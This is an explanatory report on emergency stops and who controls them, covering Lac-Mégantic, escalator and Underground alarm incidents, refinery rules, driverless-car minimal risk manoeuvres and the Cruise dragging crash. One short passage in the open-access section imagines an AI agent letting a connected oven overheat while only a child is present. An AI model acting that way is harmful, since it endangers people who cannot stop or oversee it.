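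A staged shutdown removes the danger before it removes the protection. The controls first close the feed valves to stop more chemicals entering, while a backup supply keeps the cooling and stirring going. Operators can then lower the pressure by sending gas to a flare, which burns it, or to a scrubber, which washes out the harmful part. They stop the pumps only when the contents are cool enough to be left alone. Designers also choose what each valve does if it loses power, and typically fit springs that push the feed valves shut and the cooling-water valves open.

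Shutting a valve too fast can cause a release as well. Liquid moving down a long pipe has momentum, and stopping it suddenly sends a pressure wave back along the pipe. The rise in pressure is

Δ*p* = *ρ* × *c* × Δ*v*

where *ρ* is the liquid's density, *c* is the speed of the pressure wave and Δ*v* is the change in the liquid's speed. For water flowing at 2 metres per second, with a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, the rise is 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals, or about 24 times atmospheric pressure. That could burst a weak joint. The full rise occurs if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes two seconds in a pipe 1.2 kilometres long. Closing the valve more slowly lowers the peak, but if the pipe is already leaking, more liquid escapes in the meantime.

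### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

A parked train can also depend on a running engine to stay in place, as one did before the accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on 6 July 2013. The evening before, an engineer working alone parked a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train on a slope at Nantes, 7.2 miles up the line. The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

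The train had three kinds of brake. The automatic brakes worked on every car and came on when air pressure in a pipe along the train fell quickly. The independent brakes worked only on the locomotives and needed air pressure to press them against the wheels. The hand brakes worked mechanically, without air, so the railway's rules required them to hold a parked train on their own.

The engineer set seven hand brakes, released the automatic brakes and checked that the train didn't move. But he left the independent brakes on during the check, so the check couldn't show that the hand brakes were too weak. He shut down four of the locomotives and left the lead one running to supply air, although it was smoking heavily. He and a traffic controller agreed to deal with the smoke in the morning.

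At 11:40 p.m., after the engineer had left for his hotel, someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters cut off the locomotive's fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives, and nobody started another engine. Air then leaked from the brakes for about an hour, until the train began to roll.

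| Braking force, in pounds | Hand brakes | Independent brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the engineer left | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
| When the train began to roll | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | | | about 146,700 |

The train reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of town at about 1:15 a.m. Around 6 million litres of oil escaped, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings. About 2,000 people had to leave the area. Some of the locomotives had come to rest on a rising slope beyond the town. During the evacuation, they lost their remaining air-brake pressure and rolled back towards the town until they hit the other locomotives.

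Shutting down the engine started the loss of air from the brakes. If the railway had started another locomotive, the independent brakes would probably have held the train until morning, as they had on earlier nights. But the shutdown did not cause the shortage of hand brakes. Those that were set supplied only a third of the force needed. The lead engine was already failing after a substandard repair, so it might have stopped that night even if the firefighters had not shut it down. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, and includes a separate finding that the firefighters had to shut down the engine because its oil was feeding the fire.

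The shutdown would have been harmless if the engineer had set more hand brakes. The railway's chart called for at least nine on a train of that length, but the Transportation Safety Board concluded from tests that nine would have been too few. Given how he had stopped the train, he needed 15 to 20. When investigators timed the work on a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took 17 minutes and 20 seconds, eight minutes longer than shutting them down and setting seven hand brakes.

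Several automatic defences also failed. The automatic brakes were supposed to come on when the pipe lost pressure, but their valves needed a drop of about 3 pounds per square inch a minute, and the pipe was losing only about 1. In a later test, investigators let the pressure on one car fall by 80 pounds per square inch over 75 minutes, and its brakes never engaged. A safety device on the lead locomotive would normally have applied the train's brakes when the firefighters switched off the breakers, but it was wired directly to the battery and kept its power. Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when the air ran low, but the engineer had disabled this feature by shutting them down manually.

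Other failures made the runaway more destructive. The main line had no derail, a device that throws runaway cars off the track, although the siding beside the train had one. About a third of the derailed tank cars had large breaches in their shells, which released the oil quickly. The Transportation Safety Board also blamed poor training and oversight at the railway and weak supervision by the government department, Transport Canada. The Board could not establish whether having only one crew member had contributed.

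The firefighters' decision removed a danger at Nantes, but the people who died were miles away and had no part in the decision. The controller the firefighters spoke to knew that no locomotive was running, but assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes. In August 2014 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that Canadian railways add physical defences against runaways (*Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*). One simple defence is a wheel chock, which can weigh as little as 20 pounds and works whether or not an engine is running.

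### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Some notices still give 14 January, the date before a correction listed by the consultancy IBF Solutions.

Under the regulation, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may move it to a safe position as an alternative to cutting its power. This matters when the machine would fall over or block an escape route if it stopped where it was. The machine must also send the supervisor information and alerts, according to CEMA, a trade association for farm machinery makers, but alerts help only if they arrive while there is still time to act.

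Machines that learn while working face a further limit. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article on robot lawnmowers, gives the example of a mower that must never leave its work area, whatever it learns, and so may not start cutting along the pavement. The regulation does not require a camera or any other particular sensor to protect people. Mowers already in gardens are exempt, and shops may keep selling models that were on the market before the rules applied.

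The EU's requirements for machines that use artificial intelligence in a safety function are still incomplete. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves these machines from the AI Act, which requires that a person be able to stop high-risk systems, to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed requirements. EUROGIP notes that the regulation's basic health and safety requirements apply in the meantime, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines meet the relevant requirements.

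## Who is able to stop the machine

A law can require that someone be able to stop a machine but not specify who. The person who notices the danger may not have the stop control, and stopping the machine may hurt a third person.

| System | Who is likely to see the danger | Who can order a stop | Whom the stop may hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Riders and passers-by | Anyone who reaches a button | Other riders, who may fall |
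| Underground train | Passengers | The driver, or a passenger if part of the train is in a platform | Passengers stuck in a tunnel, on this train or the next |
| Refinery | Any worker | The qualified operator in charge of the unit | Workers and neighbours, if the shutdown releases gas |
| Mine with driverless trucks | Workers on foot or in other vehicles | Controllers, and workers carrying a stop device | People driving behind a truck |
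| Robotaxi | Passengers, pedestrians and police | The company and, within limits, the passenger | The passenger and following traffic |

### Escalators

Escalators can stop more gently than they do when someone presses the emergency button. Perez cites a 1989 newspaper report that Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, or about 1.5 metres. At a typical speed of half a metre per second, that would take about six seconds. If an emergency stop took only 10 centimetres, the deceleration would be 15 times as great, and a rider not holding the handrail might fall forward. But the abrupt stop is safer for a rider whose clothing is trapped, because a glide stop could pull the clothing up to 1.5 metres further into the machinery.

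Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Still nobody pressed the button until an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

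The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that on 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing as she reached the bottom, and the person ahead of her pressed the button. Axios (2026) reported that she went to hospital with an injured hand. Perez, relying on press accounts, estimates that about two minutes passed before someone used the stop button.

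The February death shows that a marked button and a dozen witnesses are not enough to ensure that someone stops the machine. The two riders who pulled at the man had evidently seen that he needed help, so a failure to notice him can't be the whole explanation. The July case shows that a stranger can use the same button quickly.

These two cases are not enough to show that the campaign made the difference. Riders may have learned about the button from news of the death rather than from the MBTA. The July rescuer was also riding just ahead of the woman, whereas people in February were passing on a parallel staircase. Passengers had also used these buttons long before the campaign. At Boston's Back Bay station, someone pressed one during a malfunction in 2011, according to NBC10 Boston, and a passenger pressed one in September 2021, according to CBS News. Streetsblog Mass' *More Stair Struggles*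 (2021) reported that the 2021 failure sent nine people to hospital. Both incidents were pile-ups, which are harder to ignore than one man on the floor. If half of all trapped riders were already getting quick help, one quick rescue after the campaign would not be surprising even if the campaign had no effect.

Knowing about the button beforehand should still help, since a rider who has to search for it loses time. The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) recommends that riders look for the buttons as they approach an escalator.

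Publicizing a stop button also alerts pranksters to it. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that people would press them for fun and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. In London, anyone who stops an escalator on the transport authority's railways without an emergency can be fined.

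When anyone can press a stop button, it may be impossible to find out whom to fine for misusing it, which can also leave an injured rider with nobody to hold responsible. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 Maryland case in which the court refused to infer that an escalator operator had been negligent. Courts usually infer negligence only if the operator controlled whatever caused the accident, and the public shares that control when anyone can press the button.

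### Passenger alarms on trains

Since 1868, British law has required a way for train passengers to communicate with the crew, but it did not require that passengers be able to stop the train. A train halted between stations is hard for passengers to leave and for rescuers to reach. On London's Central line, pulling the alarm handle applies the emergency brake only if part of the train is alongside a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. In the tunnels, passengers who got out could step into the gap beside the wall and touch a rail that helps supply the train with 630 volts.

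The incident at Holland Park on 25 August 2013 began when a faulty motor filled part of a crowded train with smoke. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and the line's controllers had 73 seconds to radio the driver to wait at the platform, but nobody did. As the train pulled out, a passenger pulled an alarm and the train stopped after about five metres, with part of the first carriage in the tunnel.

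Because those five metres left part of the train in the tunnel, the rules required the driver to investigate before opening the doors. If the whole train had been in the platform, he would have had to open the doors first.

The driver spoke to one carriage over the alarm's intercom, where passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were saying there was a fight. On his platform camera he saw someone pulling at the doors and thought the person was trying to join the fight. Passengers pulled seven alarms in almost three minutes, but the driver's training had covered only one alarm at a time, and he mistook the new ones for the first one repeating. The intercom could connect him to only one carriage, and its panel did not show which. He told the controllers he was going to look, and left the cab without his handheld radio. The controllers then saw on camera that people were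 climbing out of his train, but could not reach him.

The first passenger climbed out between two carriages about 100 seconds after the train stopped, and about 12 others, including children, got out over the next two minutes. A staff member opened one set of doors about three minutes after the stop, while people were still climbing out, and the driver opened the remaining doors alongside the platform about a minute later. No injuries were reported.

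RAIB concluded that the passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire, although they could not have known this, and that by climbing out they had risked falling onto the track. The stop also stalled another train in the tunnel behind, whose passengers had smelled no smoke. The alarm let passengers stop the train, but they could not open the doors or find out whether anyone was responding.

Much the same thing happened at Clapham Common in May 2023. An alarm stopped a train with two of its six carriages in the tunnel, and about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). Railway Gazette reports that people broke some windows and that staff began opening the doors only after about four and a half minutes. RAIB found that staff lacked the procedures and training to manage passengers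 whose behaviour can escalate quickly. It also found that London Underground's failure to apply and retain the lessons of Holland Park was a possible factor.

The earlier investigation led to a recommendation that London Underground review the design of the alarm system. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists this as implemented because the company carried out a review, although it proposed no further action. Two of the three recommendations from Clapham Common were still open in April 2025, according to the rail regulator's letter *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Stewart, 2025).

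A halted train is an obstacle to the train behind it. Perez describes how the Metropolitan Railway dealt with this in 1898. The guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he came to a signal box sooner, and fix detonators to the rail. These small charges exploded under the wheels of an approaching train, and its driver had to stop. Engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all carried detonators on duty, so whoever was likely to be near an obstruction could protect the next train. As trains became faster, the guard had to walk further, and the method became impractical. Crews can now clip a wire across both rails, which makes the signalling system register the line as occupied and turn its signals to danger.

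### Refineries

A refinery worker may be the first to notice a leak but not know how a sudden shutdown would affect the rest of the plant. Perez explains that US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 1980. Refusing protects that worker but does not stop the unit, so others nearby remain at risk.

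After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its rules on who can shut down refinery equipment. Since October 2017, refinery employers have had to give every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. They must also give the authority to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who knows the safe shutdown sequence.

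Persuading the operator to stop the machine takes time, and the operator may be wrong. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A colleague's recommendation might correct such a mistake, but nothing in the case shows that anyone at La Porte had the right explanation in time.

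California's rule gives people living near a refinery no authority to recommend or order anything. They depend on officials, whose powers vary. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable. European law requires governments to prohibit a site from operating if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

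### Stop devices in mines

People still have to enter areas where driverless haul trucks work, for example to survey the ground or repair equipment. A mine can give them a radio device that stops the trucks. A worker who sees danger can then use it on the spot, whereas a fixed button may be far away.

The worker still has to press the stop button early enough. Suppose a hypothetical truck is travelling at 40 kilometres per hour, takes one second to respond and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It would cover about 73 metres before stopping, and a heavy load or a wet downhill road would lengthen that distance. The truck also needs its own sensors, because a worker with their back turned won't press the button.

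Misuse is easier to control at a mine than on an escalator, because the mine can train everyone who carries a stop device and record who has one. But the device doesn't protect someone who wanders in without one. A needless stop can also endanger a person driving behind the truck, so the device should stop as few vehicles as the danger allows. However, a worker with only a second to act can't be expected to choose which vehicles to stop.

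### Robotaxis

A robotaxi passenger can usually ask the car to pull over, using a screen or a phone app, but the software chooses the place, so the passenger may have to wait when the danger is inside the car, such as a medical emergency. A police officer outside can ask the company's staff to act or signal to the car by hand, which works only if the software recognises the gesture. Pedestrians normally have no control over the car, except that they can make it brake by standing in front of it, which puts them in danger.

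Regulators can withdraw a company's cars, though usually only after an accident. As Perez notes, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless taxis in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian. The suspension could prevent another accident, but it came too late to protect that pedestrian.

### Open access and misuse

Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child. The child has no account on the system and does not understand it, so she or he cannot stop the oven, although an adult with the right password could do so from another city. Perez identifies the missing safeguard as a mechanical stop, like the one on an escalator, that anyone present could use.

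There is a strong case for letting anyone nearby switch off an oven run by an autonomous agent. Anyone can recognise smoke, switching off the heat is nearly harmless, and a prank would spoil only a meal. The switch would have to cut the power directly, because a button that only sent the agent a request would not work if the agent had failed. Giving everyone the same access to a home ventilator's switch could kill the patient who depends on it.

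Whether an open control reduces harm depends on how often people misuse it and on what each stop costs. Suppose each justified press prevents an average harm *b*, each needless press causes an average harm *c*, and there are *r* needless presses for every justified one. The control reduces total harm if

*b* > *r* × *c*

If a justified press of an escalator's stop button prevents 0.5 serious injuries on average, and a needless press causes 0.01, the button prevents more injuries than it causes as long as there are fewer than 50 needless presses for each justified one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for Davis station. Pranks also usually injure different people from those the button saves, so even a button that reduces total injuries shifts risk from some people to others.

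Passengers misuse train alarms often enough to disrupt service. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, according to Perez. The figures don't include genuine alarms, so they can't show whether passengers misuse the system more often than they need it.

Designers can reduce the harm from needless alarms without restricting who can raise them. If a train alarm sends a message to the driver between stations, any passenger can report a danger, and the driver, who can see more of the line, chooses where to stop. This only works if the driver can understand the message and respond to it. Similarly, under California's refinery rule, an employee's recommendation has no effect if the operator ignores it.

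A stop button on the outside of a robotaxi would be harder to justify. It could help a pedestrian trapped against the car, but it could also halt the car in fast traffic or let a hostile stranger keep the car and its passenger from leaving. A more limited control could only prevent a stationary car from moving off. It could protect someone lying under the wheels without causing a sudden stop, but the passenger would still need a way to override it if the person at the button were a threat.

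## How a driverless car brings itself to a stop

A driverless car has to be able to stop without anyone pressing a button. When its software detects that the car can't continue the trip, it prompts the driver, if there is one, to take over. If nobody does, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down and stops in the least dangerous place it can reach. It then stays stopped, a state called the *minimal risk condition*, until someone clears it to move or tows it away.

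The level of automation determines who has to act when something goes wrong. SAE J3016, a set of definitions from the engineering association SAE International, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. Level 4 cars, which include robotaxis, must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and their makers restrict them to certain roads and conditions. Level 5 cars would do the same on any road.

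### Asking the driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves along a lane while a driver stays in the seat. They may do this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If something unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, prevents the car from continuing, it must prompt the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must prompt the driver early enough that the car can stop before getting there if the driver does nothing.

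The car must also request a takeover if the driver undoes the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Every 30 seconds, it must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it warns the driver, then requests a takeover within 15 seconds.

The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but it is not normally allowed to stop. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the car has a severe fault, such as a loss of power or a brake failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request.

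Those ten seconds help the driver more than anyone else. The regulation requires the hazard lights to come on when the manoeuvre starts, so people in the cars behind may not know until then that anything is wrong.

### Types of manoeuvre

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, classifies these manoeuvres by where the car ends up. It sets detailed requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A second part, still a draft, covers stops on the road shoulder.

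| Manoeuvre | What the car does | Main danger to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without steering along the lane | The car may leave its lane on a bend, and traffic behind may hit it |
| In-lane stop | Brakes and steers to stay in its lane | Traffic behind may hit it |
| Road-shoulder stop | Brakes and steers out of the traffic | It may hit vehicles as it crosses lanes, or block the shoulder |

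Stopping in a straight line makes sense only at low speed or on a straight road. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h without steering, on a bend with a radius of 300 metres, ends up about 2 metres off its intended path. From 130 km/h, on a gentler bend with a radius of one kilometre, it would be about 13 metres off and probably no longer on the road.

Other people use the shoulder too. ISO defines it as a place for vehicles with a problem to stop and for emergency vehicles to get past a traffic jam, so a car that stops there may block an emergency vehicle.

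ISO requires the choice of manoeuvre to depend on the state of the vehicle and the traffic around it, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. The software might first check whether the steering works and whether the cameras can still detect the lane. If so, it can then check whether a shoulder is within reach and whether the side and rear sensors are good enough for the car to cross the lanes in between. A car that has lost its rear sensors may therefore have to stop in its lane even if there is an empty shoulder beside it. The standard also allows the car to switch to another type of manoeuvre partway through.

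The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, which is usually not the quickest. If a pedestrian steps out during the manoeuvre, a separate collision-avoidance function can still brake hard. The car may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk, for example by stopping where it is illegal to do so. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the car is not allowed to return to normal driving by itself.

The ISO standard does not specify how a car should detect a failure or when it should start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. Two cars could therefore comply with the standard but respond differently to the same fault, one stopping and the other driving on.

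### Braking and the traffic behind

Regulation 157 sets manufacturers a target of no more than 4 m/s² of braking during the manoeuvre. The car may exceed this very briefly, for instance to jolt the driver into paying attention, or if it has a severe fault. The table below gives braking distances, calculated with the formula used for the robot arm, and the distance the car covers during a ten-second takeover request if it doesn't slow down.

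| Speed | Distance during the request | Braking distance | Braking time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 4 s | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 9 s | 524 m |

Suppose another car is following at the same speed and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If that driver also brakes at 4 m/s², the gap between the cars shrinks by 25 metres from 60 km/h and by 54 metres from 130 km/h. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 14 metres at either speed. The limit therefore allows an attentive following driver to brake harder than the car in front. A driver following one second behind at 130 km/h has a gap of 36 metres, which is enough if they brake at 6 m/s² but not at 4 m/s².

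Gentle braking does not help drivers who arrive after the car has stopped. At 130 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², they need about 160 metres to stop. They may not see a stationary car from that far away in fog or around a bend, and they may not realise at first that it isn't moving.

### Changing lanes to stop

The original version of Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, limited these cars to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting to change lanes. It may start sooner if, for example, the shoulder is about to end. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may come to rest across the lane marking.

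An automated car may disrupt other drivers more when it changes lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre than during an ordinary lane change. In an ordinary lane change, it may not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and it must leave a gap at least as long as the distance it travels in one second. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, it only has to aim to keep the other vehicle's braking to 3.7 m/s². If it is moving to a slower lane or the shoulder, the minimum gap is also halved, from 28 metres to 14 at 100 km/h.

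These looser limits shift some risk to the drivers whose path the car crosses, but they make the drivers behind it less likely to meet a stationary car in a fast lane. The trade-off is probably worthwhile on a motorway, where a stopped car may wait a long time for help and the lane change takes only seconds, although the regulation doesn't estimate either risk.

The car must also allow for vehicles its sensors can't see. If it detects nothing in an ordinary lane, it has to assume a vehicle is approaching at the edge of its rear sensors' range, travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On the hard shoulder, it may assume the vehicle is travelling at no more than 80 km/h.

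### Whether a stop in a traffic lane counts

J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition leaves it unclear whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane qualifies. Regulation 157 allows a car to stop in its own lane, and ISO treats an in-lane stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre. But Brettin and colleagues point out that J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example of a *failure mitigation strategy*, a last resort that it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

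J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of failure and the system's remaining capabilities. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that this approach is circular. If the condition is just the best stop a system can make, then any system that can stop will always achieve it. A car that only ever stops in its own lane would count as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

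Smith would replace the one term with two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the car can reach with whatever its automated driving system can still do. The *expected* condition is the stop it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any weakness in the driving system. The expected condition is outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the vehicle makes that impossible.

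Smith gives three examples of a car stopping in its lane. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to check its path to the shoulder, the driving system has failed, even though stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. Smith adds that such a failure may be acceptable, since engineers never design for perfection. He also admits it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

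Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, distrusts the term "minimal risk condition". He notes that J3016 doesn't require the risk to be minimal in any objective sense and explicitly excludes safety from its scope. Brettin and colleagues say that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to reach a minimal risk condition.

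A driver approaching from behind faces the same danger whichever definition applies. Smith's version would still help other road users indirectly. Regulators could use it to count how often a company's cars stopped in a lane when a car with a working driving system would have reached the shoulder, whereas those stops would count as successes under the circular definition.

### The new UN regulation

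The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries, such as the United States, that don't approve vehicles before sale.

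Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, mainly through a *safety case*, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and a company-wide safety management system. They must also monitor their vehicles on the road and report problems. The rules rely on these methods more than on strict pass-fail tests, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them, whose explanation is recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a machine that can meet far more situations than any test track can reproduce, but it makes the result depend on how closely the authorities examine the manufacturer's argument.

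An amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also renames the halt in one table, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new term means only that the risk is lower, which is easier to defend than a claim that it is minimal.

Reporting may miss some of the stops that matter most to bystanders. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. In *ADS* (2026), a proposal to reword this item, SAE read the draft as requiring no report if the vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other road users arose while it was there. The draft did not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend would not have to be reported under this item, even if other drivers had to swerve around it. SAE was commenting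 on the April text, and the drafters amended the fallback requirements again before the vote.

Regulation 185 has been adopted and would take effect in about January 2027 if it follows the timetable of Regulation 157. That regulation dates from 24 June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* (2020). Guidance on interpreting Regulation 185 was still in draft in the summer of 2026.

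### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A car can also stop correctly and then cause harm by trying to reach a better place to stop. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a law firm's report and a report on the technical causes, both commissioned by Cruise.

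The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
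|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing while the robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, and it has accelerated to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
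| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a tyre on her leg |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road and might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel spin. The software detected a fault in the car's motion but never identified a person underneath.

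The car moved off because its software had misclassified the collision. The software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before impact, although its tracking had been intermittent since the Nissan hit her. The car braked because something was occupying the road ahead. At impact she was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a person under the wheels. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

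The technical report found no broken hardware or faulty software. The system worked as designed but could not handle the situation.

Cruise's investigators stressed that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman accepts this but doesn't think it excuses the robotaxi. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing, but the robotaxi accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It also had enough information to predict that the Nissan might hit her, but its software didn't account for collisions between other road users. Even after she was thrown into its lane, the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at once. Some Cruise staff called the scenario unrealistic, but Koopman answers that designers should not let their own sense of what is likely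 override a methodical safety analysis.

He concludes from the dragging that, after a collision, a car should not move until its operator knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car. The technical report conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

If the car had waited for a remote assistant before pulling over, it would have blocked the lane for a little longer, and the pedestrian would probably have escaped the second set of injuries. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. They could see and hear that it had hit someone. Remote assistants can also make mistakes, and these assistants reported the crash as a minor collision, but a person who had just seen a pedestrian land on the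 bonnet would have had good reason to leave the car where it was.

Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, though he has no evidence of what the designers were thinking. If he is right, a measure meant to reduce delays for other drivers exposed an injured pedestrian to a much greater harm. The best rule probably depends on why the car is stopping. A car with a failing sensor and nobody near it should leave traffic, while a car that has just hit something should stay put until someone has checked the scene.

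Koopman also draws lessons about Cruise's conduct. There is no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander about two minutes later. When responders arrived, they had to use the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Koopman thinks Cruise had removed its human safety drivers too early, since a person on board could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. Cruise also kept its other cars running that night, and its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event.

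In meetings with state and federal regulators the next day, Cruise did not volunteer that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 people at the company knew. California suspended its permits on 24 October. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned and it cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the woman survived her severe injuries. He warns that the two reports are partly redacted and probably present the most favourable picture of Cruise, which was trying to regain regulators' trust. Admissions of failure in the reports are therefore more reliable than the excuses.

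### Leaving a stopped position that has become dangerous

Under Regulation 157, the driver decides when a stopped car can set off again. The automated system switches itself off at the end of the manoeuvre, the hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until they have restarted the car. In a car without a driver, a remote operator usually decides, and Kröger and Brettin note that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the car resumes driving.

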